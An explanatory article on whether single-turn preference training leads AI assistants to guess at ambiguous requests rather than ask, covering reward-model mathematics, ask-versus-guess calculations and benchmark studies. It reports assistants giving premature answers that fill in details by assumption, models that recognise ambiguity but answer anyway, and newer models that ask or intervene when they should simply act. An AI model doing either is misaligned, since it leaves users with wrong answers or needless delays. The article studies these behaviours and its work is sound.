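# Does single-turn preference training make AI assistants poor at clarification and long conversations?

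## What do preference training, ambiguity and clarification mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust it in further steps until it answers requests. One of those steps, preference training, uses judgements about which of two replies is better, and the judges usually consider only the next reply. Critics argue that this training makes assistants guess what a user means when a sensible person would ask, and do badly when a user spreads instructions over several messages.

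### From pretraining to preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in text gathered largely from the web. This makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that imitation teaches a model how to respond but not which responses are better than others.

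*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which most later work builds on. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers for a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs of preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

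People cannot rank every reply that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict the rankings. This reward model takes in a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect the numbers with human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂:

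$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that one reply is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding ten points to every reply changes nothing. Lambert notes that a preferred reply doesn't have to be good, only better than the alternatives shown. If none of the replies asked the user a question, the comparison doesn't directly show whether asking one would have been better.

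The assistant then trains against the reward model. In the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the assistant generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

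where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and the KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. The penalty, whose strength β sets, keeps the assistant close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a "bandit environment". It presents a prompt, takes one reply, gives a reward and ends the episode. Because no user writes back, a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation can influence the reward only if the human judge imagined that effect while ranking replies.

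Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The objective above has an exact solution: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each reply by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

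where *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one reply from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses nothing but that difference. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the assistant's own probabilities for the preferred reply *y*_w and the rejected reply *y*_l:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

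Here σ is the same S-shaped function that turned score differences into probabilities above. Each update of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Unlike PPO, DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this saves work. It also means that the model learns only from replies already in the dataset. In both methods, though, the training signal is a judgment of one reply to one prompt, and this is the feature that matters for conversation.

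Preference training is now only one of several steps that follow pretraining. Lambert says developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and more recently a step that merges several specialist models into one. Much of the feedback now comes from AI judges, although leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. No developer has yet released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. Outsiders therefore study the effects of preference training mostly on public datasets and smaller models, and have to infer what happens in commercial ones.

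### What "single-turn" refers to

The prompt *x* in these formulas can be any length, from one line to a conversation of twenty messages or more. Single-turn preference training means training a model on judgements of its next reply alone, however long the conversation before it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains more than 40,000 comparisons, and the conversations leading up to them average 3.5 turns. Annotators read the whole conversation but rated only the final assistant turn. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) came closer to a real exchange. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, picked the better of two replies at each turn and continued from that reply, so a conversation typically produced about four comparisons. A crowdworker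 who picked a reply that asked a question could then answer it and see the result, but only after making the choice.

Judges of single replies can reward a clarifying question, and some guidelines encourage this. Wang and colleagues told annotators that they could assume the conversation might continue, and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for final evaluations listed asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing.

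Other rules in the same projects favour answering over asking. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removes some of the cases where asking is most obviously right. The NVIDIA guidelines include a checkbox for replies that should have addressed an ambiguity, but annotators were not to tick it when the reply followed a natural reading of the prompt. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect a more general bias: annotators prefer a complete but presumptuous answer when they cannot see where a clarifying question would lead.

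### Ambiguous, underspecified and changing requests

People often leave things out, usually without harm because the context supplies the rest. Problems arise when the context is not enough, which can happen in different ways.

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. Someone who asks for the rules of football may mean soccer or American football. Zhang and colleagues use the same word in their main example, where GPT-4 and Gemini each assume one of the two readings. The InstructGPT instructions also tell labellers not to take "football" to mean American football. This leaves open whether the assistant should ask, cover both games, or choose the more likely one.

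An underspecified request has a clear meaning but lacks details that the assistant needs to do the task as the user wants. For example, a user might paste in an invitation and ask for a polite reply without saying whether they can come. Ouyang and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and say the reply should not invent the news that the user is busy now but free next weekend. That would be a premature answer, which is a full answer that fills in needed details by assumption before they are known. For a letter to Socrates, however, they allow the model to make up any context. This request leaves out just as much, but the user has no facts in mind that the model could get wrong.

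A user's intent can also change during the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a weekend itinerary in Rome for two and, after seeing it, says the children are now coming too. The first message was clear and complete, and a clarifying question at that point would have drawn a correct answer that later went out of date. The assistant needs to be able to revise the plan, removing the late-night wine bar as well as adding a playground. It may not be able to tell this user from one who intended to bring the children all along but mentioned them late, though an early question would have helped only the second user.

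Estimates of how common ambiguity is depend heavily on who is looking and for what. Labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the InstructGPT reward-model training set as ambiguous. In AmbigQA, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues use, annotators who looked for alternative readings found them in about 56% of questions that people had typed into Google. The gap partly reflects different prompts, since the InstructGPT set consists largely of requests to write something, but it also reflects how readily readers settle on one meaning without noticing another. An assistant that asked about every conceivable second reading would be tiresome. Over-asking means asking a clarifying question when the answer is already clear or is worth less than the user's time.

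### Common ground and the acts that build it

The psychologist Herbert Clark described human conversation as joint work on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share and believe they share. Speakers look for evidence that they have been understood, and listeners supply it.

Clark arranged that evidence on a ladder. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) explains the ladder with an example in which Anna tells Barny to sit down. Barny must notice that she is addressing him, hear the words, recognise what she means, and take up her proposal. Each step depends on the ones below it, so evidence that one step succeeded is also evidence that the lower ones did. If Barny sits down, Anna can conclude that he heard and understood. If she spoke in Spanish and he merely repeats the word, she knows only that he heard it. A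 request for clarification is negative evidence, from which the speaker can infer that a step has failed and roughly which one.

A grounding act is a clarification, follow-up question or acknowledgement by which speakers establish that they understand each other. (In other parts of AI research, "grounding" means linking words to what a system perceives.) *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) uses these acts to compare language models with people, and takes its examples from real conversations. In one clarification, a student described being the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, and her teacher checked, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question is a request for more information about a message the listener already understands. For example, a volunteer in an emotional-support chat, hearing that friends were upset about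 the user's new job, asked whether the user was happy about the position. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

Clarifications and follow-ups can look alike in writing, but putting "O.K." in front of them helps to tell them apart, because it sounds odd before a clarification. Benotti and Blackburn credit this test to Gabsdil (2003). If someone says there are only two people in the class, "O.K., two people?" is a strange response, so "Two people?" is a clarification. If a sergeant reports an accident and the lieutenant asks who is hurt, "O.K. Who is hurt?" sounds natural, so the question is a follow-up.

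The test is weak because "O.K." can mean anything from "I heard you" to "I have done it". A person following directions on a map may say "O.K. So you want me to go above the carpenter?", which is a clarification even though it sounds natural after "O.K." Benotti and Blackburn therefore replace "O.K." with evidence from the top of the ladder. "O.K., I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" no longer works as a question about the instruction just given.

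The choice of test changes how studies count an AI assistant's questions. Suppose a user asks for a laptop recommendation and the assistant asks about the budget. The simple test makes this a follow-up, because "O.K. What is your budget?" sounds fine, but the stricter test makes it a clarification, because "O.K., here is your laptop. What is your budget?" is absurd. Research on assistants generally follows the stricter test and counts as a clarifying question anything the assistant asks to learn what the user means before it commits to an answer. A study that uses the simple test will count many such questions as follow-ups, so its count of clarifications alone will understate how often a model asks them.

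### Three separate claims

The complaint about single-turn preference training runs together three claims that need different evidence.

- **Assistants behave this way.** They answer where they should ask, and they do worse when the same information reaches them over several messages. Researchers can test this by watching assistants at work, without knowing anything about how their developers trained them.
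- **Preference training is the cause.** Here the useful comparison is between the same model before and after preference training. Pretraining text, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning and the sheer difficulty of long conversations are all rival explanations. Zhang and colleagues put their own version of the causal claim forward as speculation.
- **Different training cures it.** This calls for a model trained in another way and then tested, in the end, with real users.

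Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A new training method may teach a model to ask good questions even if preference training never discouraged the model from asking. And even if preference training is at fault, judging longer stretches of conversation might not help, for instance because the simulated users in training don't behave enough like people.

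## Why would rating one reply at a time discourage questions?

The argument that single-turn preference training discourages questions has four steps:

1. A clarifying question gives the user nothing to use at the moment it arrives.
2. Its value lies in the better answer that the assistant can give once the user has replied.
3. A rater who judges one reply never sees that later answer.
4. The rater therefore prefers a guess, which offers something now, and training passes this preference on to the assistant.

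Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, put the argument into symbols. Let θ be what the user actually wants, *x* the user's first message and *U* the usefulness of what follows. Preference training looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim \text{raters}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[U(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

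whereas a user would want the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim \text{users}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U(\theta,x,y_1,u_1,y_2,u_2,\dots,y_T)\big]$$

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the user's further messages. In the second expression, a question *y*₁ can raise the total because it brings in the user's reply *u*₁ and so improves the answer *y*₂. The first expression contains no *u*₁ or *y*₂. Herlihy and colleagues call the resulting models "myopic". They also point to the difference between "raters" and "users" in the two formulas: a rater has to infer what somebody else wanted, and may infer it wrongly.

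*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same gap in reinforcement learning terms. Algorithms for multi-step tasks usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The one-reply "bandit" setup of Ouyang and colleagues amounts to setting γ to 0. The paper calls this choice unexplained for systems that hold conversations.

### The football example

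In May 2024 Zhang and colleagues asked three assistants who the highest-paid football player was. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé, all soccer players. Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback.

To show how labels could encourage such guesses, Zhang and colleagues imagine three users who type the same question. Two mean soccer and one means American football. The table shows how many of the three users each reply satisfies, first when judged alone and then after the user has answered any clarifying question and seen the result.

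| Assistant's first reply | Satisfied by this reply alone | Satisfied at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Names Cristiano Ronaldo | 2 | 2 |
| Names Joe Burrow | 1 | 1 |
| Asks which kind of football | 0 | 3 |
| Asks which time period | 0 | 2 |

Under single-reply labels, the majority's answer ranks first and both questions rank last. Once every user has replied, the question about the kind of football ranks first. The question about the time period only ties with the Ronaldo answer, because the assistant still assumes soccer afterwards. Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of answering directly, so their labels reward a question only if it satisfies more people than a direct answer would. They then train models on labels of this kind.

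In the right-hand column, raters see the next answer, and the score counts satisfied users instead of each user's favourite. If all three users saw the full conversations and voted for their favourite, the Ronaldo answer could still win by two votes to one, because both soccer fans get Ronaldo either way and get him sooner without the question. Showing raters the outcome may therefore not be enough if the labels record only which option each rater preferred.

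### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the more likely reading of a request has a probability of 0.7. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the assistant answers correctly whenever it picks the right reading. Asking a clarifying question takes the user time and effort, which lowers the value by 0.1, but after the user's reply the assistant succeeds 95% of the time. Guessing is worth 0.7 on average and asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the assistant should ask. But a rater who gives no credit for later turns would value the guess at 0.7 and the question at 0.

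If the more likely reading has a probability of 0.9, guessing is worth 0.9 and asking is still worth 0.85, so the assistant should guess. The rater compares 0.9 for the guess with 0 for the question, and would prefer the guess even if the probability were 0.2. Because the rater always prefers the guess, the labels carry no information about when asking is worthwhile.

Writing *p* for the probability of the likelier reading, *s* for the success rate after clarification and *c* for the cost of asking, the assistant should ask when

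$$s - c > p, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 1-p > c + (1-s).$$

The second form compares the chance that a guess is wrong with the penalty for asking plus the chance of failing even after the user replies. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that adapt to individual users, proves a rule with the same structure. It treats the accuracy of clarification as an assumption and offers no evidence of what that accuracy is in practice. This accuracy can change which option is better. If a weaker model succeeded only 75% of the time after clarification, asking would be worth 0.65, so guessing would be better even at *p* = 0.7.

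The calculation so far treats a wrong answer as merely worthless. If it does harm *L*, guessing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* and asking is worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*L* − *c*, so the assistant should ask when

$$p < s - \frac{c}{1+L}.$$

With *L* = 0 the threshold is 0.85, as before. With *L* = 4 it rises to 0.93, so the assistant that was right to guess at 0.9 should now ask. A fixed cut-off, such as "ask whenever you are less than 85% sure", will therefore go wrong on some requests. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a rule based on probability alone is not guaranteed to be optimal when the other features of the available actions vary.

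People seem to weigh similar factors, though less precisely. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants imagined receiving an instruction, such as to fetch a pot from "the cabinet", and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act or ask. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher with two possible cabinets than with one, but adding a third made no clear difference. Participants were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, as when the instruction was to break down a door with a sledgehammer.

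### Can raters foresee the value of a question?

A rater can value the next answer without seeing it. *Learning Optimal Advantage* shows that training on single replies does no harm if raters already judge a reply by everything that would follow from it. Under what the paper calls the regret model, a rater compares a reply with the best one available:

$$A^*(x,y) = Q^*(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

Here *Q*\* is the value of the whole conversation if the assistant gives reply *y* and then continues as well as possible, and *V*\* is the value of starting with the best reply. In the example with *p* = 0.7, the question scores 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 and the guess scores 0.7 − 0.85 = −0.15. An assistant trained to maximise this score one reply at a time will ask the question. Setting γ to 0 no longer matters, because the score already includes the value of later turns.

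The argument's main theoretical weakness is that judging one reply at a time leads to guessing only if raters ignore or undervalue what comes next. The paper presents the regret model as a better account of human preferences than one based on immediate reward, but its experiments use computer-generated preferences in small grid worlds, so they don't show how people rate chatbots.

Instructions can influence how far ahead raters look. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question put to people comparing two paths. Their choices favoured the short term more when they were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" than when they were asked which one they preferred. The NVIDIA guidelines, which told annotators that the conversation might continue, presumably have the opposite effect.

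Valuing a clarifying question still takes more imagination than valuing a path on a map, because the rater has to predict the user's reply and then judge whether the assistant would use it well. At *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, the question rates higher only if the rater expects the later answer to succeed more than 80% of the time. Foresight doesn't help a rater who thinks only of soccer and so misses the ambiguity. To that rater, the Ronaldo answer looks correct and the question looks pointless.

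People often like clarifying questions when they know what will follow. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators considered each of 100 ambiguous factual questions. They chose between seeing the answers to every reading and answering a clarifying question before seeing the one answer that fitted. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full list in 33, with no majority in the other 8. Unlike a rater of single replies, these annotators knew that a fitting answer would come. They also were not comparing the question with a single confident guess.

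### Answers that cover more than one reading

An assistant can state its assumption rather than guess silently or ask, as Claude 3 Sonnet did when it wrote "football (soccer)" before naming Mbappé. Stating the assumption doesn't make the guess more likely to be right, but a user who meant American football can see at once what went wrong.

The assistant can also answer both readings by naming Ronaldo for soccer and Burrow for American football. If both answers are correct and we subtract 0.05 for the extra reading, this reply is worth 0.95, more than the guess or the question. The rater can judge all of that value from the reply alone. For requests like this one, single-turn training may reward the best available reply, and asking few questions would not be a fault.

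Answering every possible reading of a question works less well as the number of readings grows. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 participants chose what a bartender or someone in a similar position should say to a question such as "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know the customer's taste and had four options to offer, they tended to list them all. With eight, they more often chose to ask what the customer wanted. Similarly, annotators in the 2023 preference test agreed unanimously on the full list only for questions with three readings or fewer.

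Herlihy and colleagues use the length of a reply as a rough measure of its burden on the user. By that measure, covering two readings of a request adds little burden when the answer is a fact and a lot when it is a ten-page plan. When the request is for an action, covering both readings is often impossible, since an assistant can't sensibly book flights to both cities a user might have meant. The case for asking a clarifying question is therefore strongest for requests with many readings, long answers or real-world consequences.

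### The case for provisional answers

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that making early assumptions is "a rational strategy" for a model trained to be helpful, because users typically expect a provisional answer straight away rather than a string of questions. They say conversations fail when the user doesn't correct a wrong assumption and the assistant carries on with it. They don't measure what users expect, but their argument does show a gap in the calculation above, which ended the conversation after a wrong guess and so left out the user's chance to correct it.

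Suppose instead that the user corrects a wrong guess with probability *r*, that correcting costs *k*, and that the assistant then succeeds at the same rate *s* as after a question. With no further harm from errors, guessing is worth

$$p + (1-p)\,r\,(s-k).$$

With *p* = 0.7, *s* = 0.95, *k* = 0.1 and a user who always corrects, this comes to about 0.96, compared with 0.85 for asking. Under these assumptions, guessing scores higher at every value of *p*, because every user has to answer a question but only those who get a wrong guess have to correct it. At *p* = 0.7, asking is better if users correct fewer than about 59% of wrong guesses.

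In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this comparison before each reply. It generates several things the user might mean, simulates the user's response to a question and to an immediate answer, and asks only if asking has the higher net expected value. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with a small open model, the assistant asked less when users could correct its answers, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. However, the users were simulated and instructed to correct any answer that missed their intent.

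Real people are less reliable at noticing faulty answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Two of the three answers each participant received broke a stated requirement. Participants whose assistant asked no questions accepted 39% of these faulty answers unchanged and named the fault in 38%. Putting 0.38 into the formula for *r* gives guessing a value of about 0.80, which again puts asking ahead. The comparison is rough, because a late delivery mentioned in a 200-word answer is harder to spot than a quarterback in an answer that was expected to name a striker.

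The same experiment found a drawback to asking questions. Participants who first answered two questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers and spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who feel understood check less carefully. Asking may therefore prevent some errors but make people less likely to catch the rest.

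Corrections also help little once a mistake has caused harm. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The version that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces told the assistant to attempt most requests and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption could cause too much harm or the request was too unclear. One example of such harm was sending an ex a text message meant for the user's spouse. Liu and colleagues' defence of provisional answers works for the football question, where the user can reply "I meant the NFL", but not for a message that the assistant has already sent.

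## Do assistants recognise ambiguous requests that they answer without asking?

An assistant that answers the football question with "Cristiano Ronaldo" may have missed the second meaning, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same either way. To handle such a request well, an assistant has to recognise that the request is ambiguous, decide that the ambiguity is worth asking about, and find a question that resolves it.

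Finding the right question is hard because most requests leave out a great deal. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) value each possible question by how much they expect the user's answer to improve the result. A question therefore has value only if some possible answer would change what the assistant should do. Suppose a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. An assistant could notice that the request mentions neither the food nor the wood of the table, and still ask about the food, which matters less in a furniture catalogue.

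### Ambiguous to whom?

Many studies of ambiguity detection take their labels from AmbigQA, whose annotators also rewrote each ambiguous question once for every reading they found. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses a sample of 1,000 questions. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and written an average of 4.3 rewrites for each.

These labels record what people could find, which may differ from what a model can produce. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only the later film has a single answer. Tang and colleagues define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number a particular model can produce.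 Larger models could produce more of AmbigQA's answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of the full list.

Some apparent failures to ask therefore result from gaps in knowledge. But the measure is strict because it counts only answers the model can give, and an assistant could sensibly ask "which film?" without knowing who voiced the snake in either film.

### Measuring detection

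The simplest test is to ask the model whether a request is ambiguous. But the question prompts the model to look for second readings, so a "yes" doesn't show that it notices them when simply answering. Direct judgements are also often poor. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) tested seven general-purpose models on CLAMBER, a benchmark of clear and unclear requests. The models correctly judged whether a request needed clarifying in 53% to 62% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

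Another approach is to collect several answers and see whether they agree. CLAIM, a method for training a model to ask, has five different language models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the disagreement is the entropy

$$E=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

If all five answers match, their entropy is 0. If one differs, the entropy is about 0.50 (using natural logarithms), which is above the method's threshold of 0.45. The method therefore treats any disagreement as a sign that the request needs clarifying.

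Comparing five models' answers misses ambiguity when all the models make the same assumption. If all five take "football" to mean soccer and name Ronaldo, the entropy is zero. The test also flags clear but hard questions as ambiguous, because the models guess differently. Yang and colleagues therefore combine it with a direct judgement and use another model to settle conflicts. On one test set, a model trained on the combined labels decided correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% for entropy alone and 73.4% for direct judgement alone. Disagreement among the five models also can't show whether any one of them recognised the ambiguity.

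Tang and colleagues' version uses a single model and filters out wild guesses. The model lists possible answers, then writes a more specific question for each one, such as who voiced the snake in the 1967 film. It answers each new question several times, and the original answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again.

A third approach is to train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's activations whether a question is ambiguous. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it reads the question. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. After training on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions from AmbigQA, the probes classified new questions with 91% to 95% accuracy. In two of the models, most of the information about ambiguity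 came from a single neuron.

The probes may be detecting something simpler than ambiguity. The clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added, such as "NBA" before "All-Star game", so a probe could do well by detecting how specific the wording is. In one model, a probe passed 90% by the second layer, which is consistent with its detecting a fairly superficial feature. However, the probes also labelled 89% to 98% of questions from a separate trivia dataset as clear.

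Zhang, Duan and colleagues then changed the activations of these few neurons while the models processed ambiguous questions that they normally answered directly. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer or asked for clarification in 52% of cases, Mistral 7B in 18% and Gemma 7B in 13%, which shows that the neurons can influence whether a model answers directly. But the researchers derived the direction of the change by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones for which the model had already declined to answer or asked for clarification, so the direction may encode that response as much as ambiguity.

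Missing details are probably harder to detect than competing readings. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, whereas nothing in the wording shows that a detail was omitted, and a model can fill it in without saying so. Software tools make some omissions easier to detect, because a missing date leaves an empty field in a booking form. Yang and colleagues mention a method, Ask-when-Needed, that asks for missing or unclear inputs before using a tool.

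### Detection and asking in the same model

A study can show that models recognise ambiguous requests but don't ask about them only if it measures both abilities in the same model. Su and Cardie did this with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered the 1,000 AmbigQA questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model checked the answers for clarifying questions. The table gives the results for six of the models when they had no retrieved background text.

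| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

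Su and Cardie describe the pattern as "knowing but not showing". The gap between the first and third columns is large, but the second column weakens the evidence for "knowing". GPT-4o flags four-fifths of the ambiguous questions, but also more than three-fifths of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguishes the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku asks for clarification most often, but does so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

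The prompt also discouraged questions by telling the models to answer directly. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allowed models to ask for clarification in a test on 200 AmbigQA questions. GPT-4o still asked in only 2.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in fewer than 1%, though GPT-4o-mini asked in 27%.

The same models behaved very differently in the main part of that study, which used 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. One was about Meta's operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its main segment. GPT-4o asked at least one clarifying question in 99% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 96%. The models worked as agents that could search, ask or answer, and the passages they retrieved contained both figures. Either difference could explain why models that almost never asked in the other setting asked almost every time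 in this one.

### When asking is one of the options

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose between acting, asking a question and proposing a change when a task contains a stated uncertainty. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one preference is unknown. The model should choose an apartment if it is best whatever the preference is, ask if the preference would change the choice, and propose relaxing a requirement if no apartment meets them all. The 4,320 tasks come in matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of uncertainty, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other.

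OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. It made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should simply have acted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on such tasks. Half of the tasks called for action, so Astra failed on about 14% of those and on less than 1% of the tasks that required an intervention. Claude failed on about 22% and 4%, respectively.

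These models are much newer than Su and Cardie's, and their main fault is the opposite one of intervening when they should act. The models' age can't explain all of the difference, because the tasks spelled out the uncertainty and offered asking as an option, whereas a user who types a short question into a chatbot does neither.

The output instructions also affected the decisions. On a subset of the tasks, Astra got both members of a matched pair right 85.7% of the time under the original prompt. That rose to 89.2% when the prompt specified exactly what each kind of response must contain, and to 95.2% when the model also had to give supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Working through the possible preferences seems to help a model identify when they all lead to the same choice.

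### Asking without resolving the ambiguity

In the accounting study, GPT-4o asked an average of 4.7 questions and gave the intended answer only 4.6% of the time. GPT-5 gave it 20.2% of the time. When Wang, Kwok and colleagues supplied the missing context, the models reached 93% and 95% respectively, so they could find the right figure once they had that context.

Poorly focused questions were part of the problem. GPT-5 touched on the right type of ambiguity in 86% of cases but focused its first question on it in only 6%, more often asking about the time period. GPT-4o also failed to use the replies. In 87% of its errors, it asked for more detail after the simulated user had already answered. Requiring four questions cut GPT-5's score to 1.5%.

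The test was hard because the simulated user could only reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Two people with financial training, each allowed one question per item, got 30% right on a sample of 50. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is worse at this than a person.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only whether a model can choose the right question to ask. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model picks from a list the question that would supply it. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the useful question is how many she had at the start. Leading models of 2024 scored above 80% on school mathematics but under 50% on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts. Choosing well requires working backwards from the goal to the missing fact, which a model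 that can solve complete problems may be unable to do.

### How often do assistants ask in real conversations?

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for grounding acts in logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They had a language model label each turn and checked a sample by hand. Assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs, which is the basis for the paper's claim that language models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification.

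That comparison is between people in different roles. The study also covers MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Those human assistants clarified in 2% of turns too. By this count, AI assistants ask at least as often as people doing a similar job.

The difference between human and AI assistants may be larger than the clarification counts show, because the study may have counted some clarifying questions as follow-ups. Users of the AI systems produced about 16 times as many follow-ups as the assistants did, whereas users in MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, produced only 1.7 times as many. If a human assistant asked what day the user wants to travel, the study would count that as a follow-up, but it is a clarifying question under the stricter test described earlier. The researchers at first disagreed mainly over which questions were clarifications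 and which were follow-ups.

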